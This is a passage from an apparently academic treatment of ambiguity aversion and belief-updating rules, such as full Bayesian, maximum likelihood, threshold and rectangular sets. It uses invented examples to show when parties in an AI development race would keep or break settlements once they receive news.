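Hill rejects the way the argument represents the party's expectations. His investor in a drug company would face the conflict only if she expected to learn only whether the drug had performed badly. But she might think the company could also say nothing, publish its full results or issue a vague statement. Her present preference would then cover several future situations, and she might favour one asset in some of them and another in others. Whichever she favours today, her preference would agree with at least one of those later ones. The argument then fails because it needs today's preference to match a single later one.

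If she expects only that one announcement, Hill argues, dynamic consistency requires her beliefs to have a form equivalent to Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets. Someone with such beliefs would not make Ellsberg's choices. If she does make them, she must expect some other set of possible announcements.

This is a good defence of ambiguity-averse parties against the charge of irrationality, but it gives their partners little reassurance. A government that is unclear about what intelligence to expect can be consistent in Hill's sense and still leave the settlement when a particular report arrives. The defence is also harder to use if the settlement schedules an inspection and specifies what the inspectors will publish, because each party then knows what news to expect.

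Researchers also disagree about whether a reversal is a failing. Bastianello and colleagues treat dynamic consistency as a basic requirement of rationality, because a party without it can choose one option today and regret that choice tomorrow whatever it learns. They quote an opposing view from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think the requirement is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. On that view, a party in the three-outcome example could reasonably say that it signed a deal with known odds and now holds one with unknown odds. Its partner could reply that both sides knew this would happen if a decisive system were coming, and that the partner had stopped racing because it relied on the plan.

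### Reports that widen every estimate

In the three-outcome example, only one of the two possible announcements leads the party to leave, but other news can destroy a hedge whichever way it turns out. Bleichrodt and colleagues built such a case into their experiment. A bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. In each half, 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both halves. A player who bet on blue for an odd card and yellow for an even one had 67 chances in 200 of winning, whatever the proportion. But once the player learned whether the card was odd or even, only one of those bets still counted, and its chance of winning could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds.

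This is called *dilation*, which means that the range of estimates widens whatever the party learns. It can happen even if the party starts with exact odds. In the unreliable-report example, also invented, a settlement has a known 0.55 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. Leaving is worth 0.5 for certain, so the party prefers to stay. It then receives an intelligence report that predicts whether the settlement will be worth 1. The report is correct with probability r, but the source might be well informed or passing on a rival's deception, so the party thinks r could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

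After a favourable report, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the settlement will pay as

0.55r / (0.55r + 0.45(1 − r))

After an unfavourable report, r and 1 − r change places.

| Accuracy of the report (r) | Chance of payment after a favourable report | Chance of payment after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The party fears that a favourable report comes from a misleading source and that an unfavourable one comes from a reliable source. Either way, its worst-case chance falls to about 0.34. It can get 0.5 by leaving, so it leaves after either report. Before the report, its chance averaged 0.55 however accurate the source was, because the possible good news offset the possible bad news. The two no longer offset each other once the party has received one of them.

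The party again reverses its plan when it leaves. Before the report arrives, staying whatever the report contains is worth 0.55, and leaving whatever it contains is worth 0.5. Staying only after a favourable report is worth 0.425 in the worst case, and so is staying only after an unfavourable one. The party's best plan is therefore to stay whatever the report contains, yet it would leave after either report. This also violates the sure-thing principle in Savage's informal sense.

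The party would leave after a favourable report only if it took seriously the possibility that such reports are correct less than 45 percent of the time. That is reasonable if a rival may control the source, but less reasonable if the source is just a noisy benchmark. If r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the party would stay after a favourable report but still leave after an unfavourable one. Leaving would still reverse its original plan, because beforehand, leaving only on bad news would have been worth 0.525, and staying regardless 0.55.

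Dilation occurs when a party considers every possible level of a report's accuracy, instead of averaging them, and then acts on the worst. Distrust of the source is not enough to cause it. In Noor and Yang's model, a person who doubts a signal averages the official account of how it arises with an alternative account, weighting each by how much they trust it, and then applies Bayes' rule once. A party that averaged its estimates of r to 0.5 would conclude that the report was worthless and keep its original estimate of 0.55.

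### When free information does harm

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar result that Bayesian decision-makers always find it worthwhile to get free information before making a final decision. In the unreliable-report example, a free report lowers the value the party places on an option from 0.55 to 0.5. If the party foresaw this, it would give up to 0.05 in value to avoid receiving the report. In the three-outcome example, it would give up to 1/12 to avoid learning whether a decisive system was coming.

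The news hurts the party by changing its own later choice, so the harm would occur even if the party were alone. The Hirshleifer effect, by contrast, depends on someone else refusing to share a risk. Hanany and Klibanoff cite this harm from changed choices as one reason to want dynamic consistency, which guarantees that information never has negative value.

Hill replies that the calculation misrepresents what the party expected to learn. He argues that an ambiguity-averse person turns down free information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive, in which case it was not really free. A government might reasonably refuse an early, unreliable briefing if it thought the briefing would spoil a better one later. It is less clear how the reply would help a government that expected no other news.

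People may not actually dilate. In *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, Tang (2020) considers a bet that pays $20 if a fair coin lands tails. A message announces the result, but it is true only if someone draws a red ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue. Under full Bayesian updating, an ambiguity-averse person should value the bet less after either message. Tang cites an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which ambiguity-averse people typically did not change their valuation. This suggests that a party might handle unreliable reports better than the example implies.

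Tang proposes a different way of updating that fits this finding. For each possible truth, the party uses the level of accuracy that would make the message it received most likely. In the unreliable-report example, the highest probability of a favourable report is 0.7 whether or not the settlement will pay, so the chance of payment remains 0.55 and the party stays in the settlement. But Tang's method applies only if the party knew the odds before the message arrived, so it cannot prevent the reversal in the three-outcome example, where the odds were ambiguous from the start.

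## How do the updating rules differ, and which settlements does each protect?

When a party with a set of priors receives news, it has to decide which priors to keep and then revise those. The main rules all revise priors by Bayes' rule and differ only in which ones they keep. Full Bayesian updating, which produced the reversals described so far, keeps every prior. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. Two parties that start with the same estimates and sign the same settlement, but use different rules, can respond to the same news in opposite ways.

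### One piece of good news, two responses

The equal-share example shows how the updating rules differ when the party has a range of estimates instead of one. As before, winning a race is worth 1, losing it 0 and honouring the settlement 0.5. The range consists of two invented priors, p1 and p2, and every weighted average of them.

| Prior | Chance of good news (G) | Chance of winning a race after G | Value of "honour unless G, then race" |
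|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| p2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The prior halfway between them is the single estimate from the earlier version of the example, in which the party planned to leave on good news. The ambiguity-averse party plans to stay. Its exit plan is worth only 0.47 in the worst case, while always honouring is worth 0.5. (After any other news, it expects under every prior to lose a race more often than it wins, so it never wants to race then.)

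Now G arrives. A party that uses full Bayesian updating proceeds as follows.

1. Keep every prior that gave the news a positive probability.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to each of them.
3. Value each option by its lowest expected utility over the results.

Its chance of winning now ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, so it values racing at 0.4 and honours the settlement as planned.

A party that uses maximum likelihood updating adds a selection step.

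1. Find the highest probability that any prior gave to the news.
2. Discard every prior that gave the news less than that.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to the remaining priors, and value each option by its lowest expected utility over the results.

The highest probability is 0.6, and only p2 reaches it. The party values racing at 0.8 and leaves, which is a reversal.

The party had planned to stay because of p1 and the priors close to it, and it discards these because they gave G a low probability. In an AI race, pessimism about winning and a low expectation of good news may well go together, because an estimate that rates the party's technology highly will tend to predict both a strong benchmark result and a win. If pessimism about winning instead went with a high expectation of good news, maximum likelihood updating would do no harm. For example, p1 might give G a probability of 0.3 and a win after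 G a probability of 0.8, while p2 gave them 0.6 and 0.4. The party would again plan to honour the settlement, keep p2 after G, and value racing at 0.4.

Both rules have a weakness. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends full Bayesian updating, which keeps every prior, by arguing that a cautious person would not reject an estimate without being sure it was wrong. But the rule also keeps estimates that gave almost no chance to what happened. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, gives the example of a saver who consults three forecasters. They put the chance that the economy will not grow at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. When unemployment figures rule out growth, a full Bayesian updater still uses all three forecasts. A maximum likelihood updater uses only the third, even though the second forecaster gave the outcome nearly as high a chance.

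### Rules in between

A natural compromise is to discard only the priors that did badly. The party picks a threshold t between 0 and 1, and keeps a prior p after G if

p(G) ≥ t × max over q in C of q(G)

The rule is full Bayesian updating when t is 0 and maximum likelihood updating when t is 1. Epstein and Schneider (2007) used a test of this kind in *Learning Under Ambiguity* to model investors who learn about stock returns. Kovach identified which patterns of choice correspond to the rule and let the threshold vary with the news, so a party might draw stronger conclusions from a verified benchmark than from a rumour.

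In the equal-share example, a prior that puts weight w on p2 and the rest on p1 gives G a probability of 0.3(1 + w). After G, the party's chance of winning under that prior is (0.4 + 1.2w)/(1 + w), which reaches 0.5 when w is 1/7. With that weight, the prior gave G a probability of about 0.343, which is 4/7 of 0.6, the highest probability any prior gives G. The party therefore leaves if its threshold is above 4/7.

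| Threshold (t) | Lowest probability of G among the priors kept | Value of racing after G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | honour |
| 4/7 | 0.34 | 0.50 | indifferent |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.70 | race |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | race |

So a party can break this settlement even with a rule far from the extreme one. It only has to discard estimates that gave the news a little over half the highest probability any estimate gave it.

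Kovach proved that a party with a higher threshold is less ambiguity averse after the news, meaning it is more willing to give up a sure thing for an uncertain one. This helps to explain why dropping priors is dangerous for a guaranteed share. The share is worth 0.5 under every prior, so dropping priors doesn't change its value, while the value of racing can only rise. If the settlement's payoff is also ambiguous, dropping priors can raise the value of either option, so the change could favor either the settlement or racing.

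Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes a different compromise. The party moves each of its priors towards a maximum likelihood prior by averaging the two, with weight α on the maximum likelihood prior, and then applies Bayes' rule to the results. In the equal-share example, the party keeps only the priors with a weight of at least α on p2, so it leaves if α is above 1/7. Here the priors lie on a line, and for every α there is a threshold that keeps the same ones. In general the two rules differ, because Cheng's can drop a prior that gave the news a higher probability than one it keeps.

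Under these rules, one favourable result can lead an ambiguity-averse player to prefer unknown odds to known ones. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) compares two urns, each containing a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in one urn, and the player knows nothing about how it was decided in the other. Before any draws, the player values a $1 bet on black at 1/2 for the coin urn and 1/3 for the ambiguous one. Then one black ball is drawn from each urn and put back. With a threshold of 0.8, the player now values the next bet on black at 5/9 for the coin urn and 7/12 for the ambiguous urn, even though both urns gave the same evidence. The bets are on new draws and the player has not abandoned a plan, so this is not a reversal in the sense used here. But it suggests that a single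 success might quickly remove the caution that led a party to settle.

The order of the news can matter as well. In another of Kovach's examples there are four possible states of the world, with probabilities

1/4, 1/4 − b, 1/4 + 2b, 1/4 − b

where b is somewhere between 0 and 1/8. Suppose a party would win a race only in the first state, and its guaranteed share is worth 0.6. If a single report rules out the last two states, a maximum likelihood updater concludes that b is 0, values racing at 1/2 and honours the settlement. If one report rules out the fourth state and a later one rules out the third, it concludes from the first report that b is 1/8. It carries this conclusion forward, values racing at 2/3 after the second report, and leaves. Both routes give it the same information. Full Bayesian updating avoids the problem, and the party values racing at 1/2 either way. A party can also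 avoid it by returning to its original set each time and testing every prior against the whole record, as Epstein and Schneider's investors do in Heyen's restatement of their rule.

### Why full Bayesian updating protects a guaranteed share

Under full Bayesian updating, a party abandons a guaranteed share only if all its priors favour leaving, so its departure is a planned exit. The proof uses an inequality from Pires. Let s be the utility of the guaranteed share, and let r(p) be the expected utility, under prior p, of racing after event G. Suppose every prior gives G positive probability.

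1. After G, the party values racing at the lowest r(p) in the set. It leaves only if this is more than s, which means that r(p) is more than s for every prior.
2. Multiply both sides by p(G), then add (1 − p(G))s to each. For every prior, p(G)r(p) + (1 − p(G))s is more than s.
3. The left side is what prior p says the plan "honour unless G, then race" was worth before the news. Since the plan beats s under every prior, it also beats s in the worst case.
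4. The party therefore ranked this plan above always honouring before G arrived.

The same reasoning applies whatever the party planned to do after other news. Switching to racing after G is an improvement under every prior, so the party's best plan must already have included it.

In the example, the chance of winning after G is 0.4 under p1, so leaving is better under some priors but not others, and the party stays. If that chance were 0.55, leaving would be better under every prior. The exit plan would be worth 0.515 in the worst case, more than the 0.5 from honouring, and the party would sign intending to leave on good news. A partner that knew the party's range could work this out before signing.

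The proof holds as long as the share is certain once G has arrived, even if the share varies with the news, so it also covers an agreement that gives the leader 0.567 and the laggard 0.433. It does not cover a share that the rival might fail to hand over, because the party would then have a range of estimates for the settlement too and would no longer be comparing a gamble with a sure thing.

Pires also proved a converse, which uses the following condition. If a party is indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount after some news, then before the news it was indifferent between the sure amount whatever happened and an exit plan, which pays the gamble after that news and the sure amount otherwise. Consider a party that uses the worst-case rule before and after the news, ignores what might have been, and gives the news a positive probability under every prior. It meets the condition for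 all gambles only if it uses full Bayesian updating. Threshold rules meet half of the condition. Kovach showed that a party using one never prefers the sure amount after the news if it preferred the exit plan beforehand. The party therefore carries out its planned exits, but it may also make unplanned ones.

A full Bayesian updater can still reverse its plans when offered a guaranteed share, but only by staying when it had planned to leave. If the two options in the unreliable-report example are exchanged, the settlement is worth 0.5 for certain and a race has a known 0.55 chance of success. The party's best plan is to race whatever the report contains. After either report, however, the race's worst-case chance of success falls to about 0.34, so the party stays in the settlement, which would give its partner no reason to complain.

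The drawback of this protection is that the party may barely respond to evidence. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, considers an investor who knows nothing about a revolutionary drug and so treats every cure rate from 0 to 1 as possible. Under full Bayesian updating, the first trials leave that range unchanged. Maximum likelihood updating has the opposite fault and immediately narrows the range to a single estimate. In Heyen's ambiguous urn, a full Bayesian updater would value a bet on black at 1/3 even after a thousand black draws, because one of its priors assigns probability 1 to the third ball being white. A government in the same position would indefinitely honour a settlement that guaranteed it a share worth more than that, but only because no number of good results could raise its worst case.

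Hill's alternative lets a party hold some beliefs more confidently than others. The party has a small set of priors for low-stakes purposes, and larger sets that represent only what it believes with more confidence. For each set, the party drops the priors that gave the news less than some minimum probability, and the minimum is lower for the larger sets. If no prior in the small set passes, the party uses a larger set, so a shock can widen its range of probabilities. A government with a precise model in which a rival's breakthrough was almost impossible would become less sure of its odds after the breakthrough, whereas under the other rules it would keep the model. A wider range lowers the worst case for racing, which makes a guaranteed share more attractive, but it would also lower the worst case for a settlement with uncertain payments.

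### Why maximum likelihood updating protects the three-outcome settlement

In the three-outcome example, the party breaks the settlement under full Bayesian updating but honours it under maximum likelihood updating. The news that a decisive system was coming had a probability of 1/3 + a, where a is the chance that a new method decides the race. Under maximum likelihood updating, the party keeps only the value of a that makes this news most likely, which is the highest, 5/12. The settlement is then worth 5/9 and racing 4/9.

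Gilboa and Schmeidler explain why this happens in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993). They considered a party that uses its original preferences to rank its options after the news. To do so, the party has to assume what outcome each option would have given if the news had been different, and it assumes the same outcome for every option. They showed that, under certain conditions, assuming the best possible outcome is equivalent to maximum likelihood updating. If different news would have brought the best outcome, the party's worst case is that the news it received was likely all along, so it judges its options by the priors that gave that news the highest probability. Pires describes this attitude as disappointment that the event occurred.

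In the three-outcome example, the best outcome really would have followed. If nobody builds a decisive system, the settlement and the race both yield 1, the highest value in the example. The party therefore makes the same comparison after the news as it did when it planned, 2/3 for the settlement against 7/12 for racing, and reaches the same decision.

Full Bayesian updating also assigns a payoff to the outcome that did not occur, but a different one. Under Pires's condition, the party in effect assumes that different news would have brought it a sure amount equal to what the option is worth to it now. A guaranteed share comes close to making this true because it pays the same amount whatever the news. Each rule protects the settlement whose terms match the payoff assumed for the outcome that did not occur.

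Gilboa and Schmeidler's result holds only for some sets of priors, because the party must satisfy both the worst-case rule and Choquet expected utility, a theory in which it gives each event a weight and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. This means that its set must contain every prior that gives each event at least the lowest probability the party gives it, and that these lowest probabilities must satisfy a further condition. There must also be a best outcome to fill in. Wang (2003) notes that, to keep satisfying the Choquet theory after the news, the party can fill in only the best and the worst payoffs.

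The three-outcome set meets these conditions but the equal-share set does not, and the difference can affect the choice. Suppose the guaranteed share in the equal-share example is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5. A maximum likelihood updater values racing after G at 0.8, so it leaves. If the party instead fills in the best outcome, a win worth 1, for all other news, then in the worst case racing after G is worth 0.82 and honouring is worth 0.85, so the party would stay. Cheng gives a similar counterexample and a repair that works for any set of priors, under mild technical assumptions. The repair is to fill in an outcome so good that the worst case for every option is one where the news has a high probability. For racing in the equal-share example, that outcome must be worth at least 1.2, which is better than winning the race.

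Maximum likelihood reasoning can cause reversals even in a party that is indifferent to ambiguity. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov 2025) describes a person who has a best guess and a set of other priors they consider plausible. Before any news, the person acts on the best guess alone. After the news, they move to the plausible prior that gave the news the highest probability, choosing the one closest to the old guess if there are several, and then apply Bayes' rule. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who thinks all three colours are equally likely, but cannot rule out any mixture of blue and green, is indifferent between bets on red and blue. If they learn that the ball is not green, they infer that the urn probably held many blue balls and prefer to bet on blue.

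Suppose a party in the three-outcome example has a best guess of a = 0.3. It values racing at 0.7 and the settlement at 2/3, so it plans to race. When it learns that a decisive system is coming, it revises its guess to a = 5/12 and prefers the settlement. This reversal helps the partner, but a different agreement would produce a harmful reversal.

### No rule keeps every settlement

As an example of such an agreement, suppose the party leads in new methods, lags in existing ones, and accepts a claim on whatever existing methods produce. The settlement pays 1 if an existing method decides the race, racing pays 1 if a new method does, and both pay nothing if nobody builds a decisive system. With the same range of estimates, the settlement is worth 1/3 and racing 1/4 in the worst case, so an ambiguity-averse party plans to honour it. After news that a decisive system is coming, a full Bayesian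 updater values the settlement at 4/9 and racing at 3/7, so it stays. A maximum likelihood updater values them at 4/9 and 5/9, so it leaves. Suleymanov's ambiguity-neutral party with a best guess of 0.3 had also planned to stay, but it leaves after the news.

The table compares five rules on this existing-method settlement and the three earlier examples. In each case, the party's best plan was to honour the settlement whatever it learned.

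| Rule | Equal share | Three-outcome | Existing-method | Unreliable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | kept | broken | kept | broken |
| Threshold of 0.7 | broken | broken | kept | broken |
| Threshold of 0.9 | broken | kept | broken | broken |
| Cheng's rule, α = 1/8 | kept | kept | broken | broken |
| Maximum likelihood | broken | kept | broken | kept |

Every row has at least one failure, and so would any other rule of this kind. Once a decisive system is coming, the three-outcome and existing-method settlements leave the party with the same two bets, but keeping both agreements would require it to choose a different bet in each case. A consequentialist party must choose the same bet in both cases, so it breaks one of the agreements.

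A rule between the two extremes is not necessarily safer either. A party with a threshold between 4/7 and 4/5 breaks both the equal-share and the three-outcome settlements, although each extreme rule keeps one of them. Kovach found a similar pattern, in which someone would rank two investments one way under both extreme rules and the other way under a rule in between. Cheng's rule keeps both settlements if α is between 1/10 and 1/7, but that range depends on the invented numbers and would be little use to a negotiator.

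Under maximum likelihood updating, the party keeps the unreliable-report settlement for a doubtful reason. It starts with a known 0.55 chance that the settlement will pay. A favourable report is most likely if the source is usually right, so the party assumes an accuracy of 0.7 and raises the chance of payment to 0.74. An unfavourable report is most likely if the source is usually wrong, so the party assumes an accuracy of 0.3 and again raises the chance to 0.74. Suleymanov lists confirmation bias, in which people read contrary evidence as support for what they already believe, among the errors that a maximum likelihood model can reproduce. A party that updates this way might also ignore a genuine warning that its partner is cheating.

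The rules agree when every prior gives the news the same probability, because no prior then fails a test based on likelihood. If p1 and p2 both gave G a chance of 0.45 but still disagreed about what would follow, a maximum likelihood updater would keep both, value racing at 0.4 and honour the guaranteed share. The proof for full Bayesian updating would then cover all the rules in the table. A party's priors are more likely to agree on the probability of a routine test result than on that of a surprise breakthrough. The party may have a well-founded estimate of how often a routine test yields a high score and still be very unsure what a high score means for a race.

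Cheng uses the same idea to test a result about persuasion. Other economists, assuming full Bayesian updating, had constructed an example in which a sender gains by keeping a receiver unsure how the sender's messages relate to the truth. If the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood, their scheme does worse than the best scheme with known odds. Cheng then designed an ambiguous scheme in which each message has the same probability however the sender generates it. The sender gains from this scheme under every rule in Cheng's family. A rival could use the same design to influence a signatory's decision without knowing which of these rules the signatory follows.

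### Rebuilding the range from fresh estimates

So far, the party has started from the range it held when it signed. An organisation might instead replace the old range when data arrive with a new one drawn around its latest estimate. Yan (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that this can reverse a decision even if every estimate is statistically sound.

Yan's example can be read as a settlement. Honouring it is worth 0.3, while racing is worth 1 if the party is ahead and −1 if it is behind. The party puts its chance of being ahead between 0.3 and 0.7, with a best estimate of 0.5. It then receives an assessment that is favourable with probability 0.8 if it is ahead and 0.2 if it is behind.

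After a favourable assessment, full Bayesian updating moves the range to about 0.63 to 0.90. Racing is then worth about 0.26 in the worst case, so the party stays. Staying agrees with its original plan, because racing only after a favourable assessment was worth 0.286 beforehand, less than the 0.3 from honouring. If its analysts instead start afresh, their best estimate is 0.8, the same as under Bayes' rule, but they put a range of 0.7 to 0.9 around it. Racing is then worth 0.4 in the worst case, and the party leaves.

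The guaranteed-share proof does not apply here, because the party no longer judges racing by the priors it held when it signed. By drawing a narrower range, the analysts have in effect dropped the most pessimistic of those priors. They did not drop them for predicting the news badly, since the new range also leaves out some of the most optimistic priors, which predicted it best. If the lower end of the new range had been below 0.65, the party would have stayed.

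The mismatch is easy to see in the odds. A favourable assessment multiplies the odds of being ahead by four under every prior, so after full Bayesian updating the highest odds in the range are still about 5.4 times the lowest. In the rebuilt range they are only about 3.9 times the lowest. Yan proves a general version of this for evidence that can be arbitrarily weak and can point towards any of the possibilities. If there is any ambiguity to begin with, no rebuilding method can both match the updated range every time and narrow to a single estimate short of certainty.

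Yan does not object to narrowing a range as data accumulate, which is good practice, but doing so changes the standard by which the party judges its earlier plan. Yan suggests restricting organisations to rebuilding methods that reproduce the updated range. A party that accepted this restriction would have to give up some of the precision its analysts claimed. Without it, the party would be harder to predict, because a partner that knew its opening range and updating rule would still have to guess how wide a range the analysts will draw next year.

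## Can beliefs be arranged so that plans always hold?

An ambiguity-averse party never reverses its plans if it knows what kinds of news to expect and its set of priors has the right form for that news. It then satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but it can no longer believe whatever its evidence suggests. In the three-outcome example, the beliefs that prevent a reversal also make the party reject the settlement from the start. In the equal-share example, the party still signs the settlement and keeps it.

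### Working backwards

The standard theory comes from *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2003. At each point in a fixed event tree of possible news, the party has a range of estimates of what it will learn next. It values a plan by starting at the end of the tree and working back:

V_t(h) = u(h_t) + β × min over m in M_t of E_m[V_{t+1}(h)]

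Here h is a plan, h_t is what it yields at date t, and β is the weight on the next period relative to the current one. M_t is the set of estimates of the next piece of news, given what the party knows at t. So a plan's value today is today's payoff plus β times the worst-case average of its possible values tomorrow.

In the three-outcome example, all the payoffs come at the end, so u(h_t) drops out and β can be 1. After news that a decisive system is coming, the settlement is worth 3/7 and racing 4/9. If no system is coming, both are worth 1. The party puts the chance that a system is coming between 7/12 and 3/4, and the higher figure is worse for both options. Working backwards, it values them at

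settlement: 3/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 1 = 4/7, or about 0.571

racing: 3/4 × 4/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 0.583

The party therefore prefers racing both before and after the news. Its preference cannot reverse under the backward calculation, because improving what a plan yields after one piece of news can only improve the plan as a whole.

But when the party applied the worst-case rule only once, to its whole set of priors, it valued the settlement at 2/3. The two methods agree for every plan only if the set of priors has a particular form.

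### Rectangular sets

Suppose that the news will be either E₁ or E₂. Savochkin and colleagues write the required form as

C = {αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ : α from α_low to α_high, p₁ in C₁, p₂ in C₂}

The number α is the probability of E₁, and C₁ and C₂ are the party's sets of estimates after E₁ and after E₂. A set with this form is called *rectangular*. It contains every combination of an estimate of α, an estimate of what follows E₁ and an estimate of what follows E₂, even if the three come from different priors. In a longer tree, the same must hold at every branching point.

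Epstein and Schneider proved that a party is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to every prior. Dynamic consistency means that if two plans are the same up to today, and the party will find one at least as good as the other whatever it learns next, then it finds that plan at least as good today. The theorem assumes that the party uses the worst-case rule at every point in the tree, ignores branches that can no longer occur, rules out nothing in the tree beforehand, and has tastes that meet some standard conditions.

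The original three-outcome set is not rectangular because a single unknown number, a, determines both the chance that a decisive system is coming and the odds between the two methods. If a is high, a system is likely to come and a new method is likely to produce it. The party has no prior in which a system is very likely and an existing method is more likely than a new one to produce it, but the backward calculation uses that combination to value the settlement.

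### The smallest rectangular set

Every set of priors has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the three-outcome example, the party can construct it as follows.

1. Find the range for the news. The chance that a decisive system is coming is 1/3 + a, which runs from 7/12 to 3/4.
2. Find the range after the news. If a system is coming, the chance that an existing method produces it is (1/3)/(1/3 + a), which runs from 4/9 to 4/7. If none is coming, there is nothing left to estimate.
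3. Combine every number in the first range with every number in the second.

The table shows the four extreme combinations.

| Chance of a decisive system | Chance of existing method, given a system | Overall chance of existing method | Overall chance of new method | Settlement | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/12 | 4/7 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 4/9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
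| 7/12 | 4/9 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The first two rows are the ends of the party's original range, and the last two are new. The settlement's worst case is now in the last row, where it is worth 4/7. Racing's worst case is still in the second row, where it is worth 7/12. This is more than 4/7, so the party never signs.

The settlement fails only if an existing method decides the race. The party used to be sure that the chance of this was 1/3, but in the enlarged set it ranges from 0.26 to 0.43. Racing fails only if a new method decides the race, and the chance of that still ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. The enlargement therefore removes the settlement's only advantage, which was that its odds were known.

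Bastianello and colleagues describe the same construction as adding experts to a panel. Each new expert combines one existing member's odds for the news with forecasts of what would follow each possible piece of news, taken from possibly different members. The original experts all stay, and the enlarged panel spans the same opinions as the old one about the news itself and about what to expect once it arrives. The new experts can still change today's decision, because each can veto any choice that requires unanimity.

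### Which settlements survive the enlargement

Adding priors can lower the worst case of an uncertain option but never raise it, and it doesn't affect an option that has the same value under every prior. So a party that would sign for a guaranteed share with its original set of priors will also sign with the larger set.

In the equal-share example, good news has a chance between 0.3 and 0.6, and the chance of winning a race after it is between 0.4 and 0.8. The original set paired the two low numbers and the two high ones. The enlarged set also pairs a 0.6 chance of good news with a 0.4 chance of winning. The plan of leaving on good news is then worth

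0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44

This is down from 0.47, while the half share is still worth 0.5, so the party signs. It stays in the settlement after good news because it still values racing at only 0.4.

A settlement with uncertain payments can also survive. In the existing-method settlement, the party receives 1 only if an existing method decides the race. The party's worst case falls from 1/3 to 7/27 (about 0.26), but this is still slightly above the 0.25 from racing, so it signs and honours the deal.

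The unreliable-report settlement does much worse. Its chance of paying could be as low as 0.34 after either report, and the enlarged set includes a prior under which it is 0.34 after both. The party now values the settlement at 0.34 before any report arrives, and prefers the sure 0.5 from leaving. It turns down a deal with known and favourable odds only because it expects a report it does not trust.

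### Doubting known odds

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this difficulty. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, with green making up the rest. The player will first learn whether the ball is green. A bet on blue or green has a known 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on red or green could be as low as 1/2, so an ambiguity-averse player prefers the first. In the smallest rectangular set containing these priors, the first bet's worst case falls to 4/9 while the second's stays at 1/2, so the player now prefers the second. Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency is possible with many priors, but that ambiguity makes it problematic in some settings.

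They attribute the problem to bets that depend on more than the next piece of news. Their theory does not restrict what the party believes about the next step, so the party can still prefer known odds in a bet that the next announcement will settle. But the party cannot let uncertainty at one stage offset uncertainty at another.

An invented example, based on their model of an ambiguous random walk, shows when this is reasonable. Each quarter a developer's lead either widens or narrows, and the chance that it widens is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer thinks this chance might change each quarter depending on what has already happened, its set is already rectangular. If it thinks the chance is fixed but unknown, its set is not rectangular. Consider a bet that the lead will move the same way in two successive quarters. With a fixed chance, the probability of winning is at least 0.5. With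 a changing one, the chance of a repeat could be 0.4 after either movement, so the worst-case probability of winning is only 0.4. A developer that believes the chance is fixed would have to disregard that belief to make its set rectangular.

The objection is strongest when neither option is ambiguous. Bastianello and colleagues return to their climate example with two policies. The first succeeds only if sensitivity is low, which has a known chance of 1/3, and the second succeeds if it is medium or high, which has a known chance of 2/3. The government expects to learn whether sensitivity is high, so it enlarges the set of probabilities it considers. The worst-case chance of success becomes 1/9 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so the government chooses the first. Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal as a response to the extra ambiguity that the news will bring. But a minister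 might find it hard to explain why the government chose a policy that every expert on the original panel considered half as likely to work as the alternative.

A party that wants to keep its known odds could shrink its set instead of enlarging it. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, showed that in Ellsberg's urn this goes too far. Their argument carries over to the three-outcome example. Take two priors, with chances a and b for a new method, and combine the first one's estimate of the news with the second one's odds after it. The overall chance of an existing method is then

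(1/3 + a) × (1/3)/(1/3 + b)

This equals 1/3 only if a and b are equal. A party that keeps the known 1/3 and wants a rectangular set must therefore have a single prior, which means it is no longer ambiguity averse.

Riedel and colleagues distinguish the priors the evidence supports from the priors the party uses to make decisions, and let the second set extend beyond the first. They see this as a sophisticated response to a conflict between what the party knows and the order in which it will learn more. Two conditions keep the second set within the smallest rectangular set that contains the first. One is that if the evidence supports exactly one prior, the party uses it. The other is that if the next piece of news will settle two bets, and every prior the evidence supports favours the first bet, the party favours it too.

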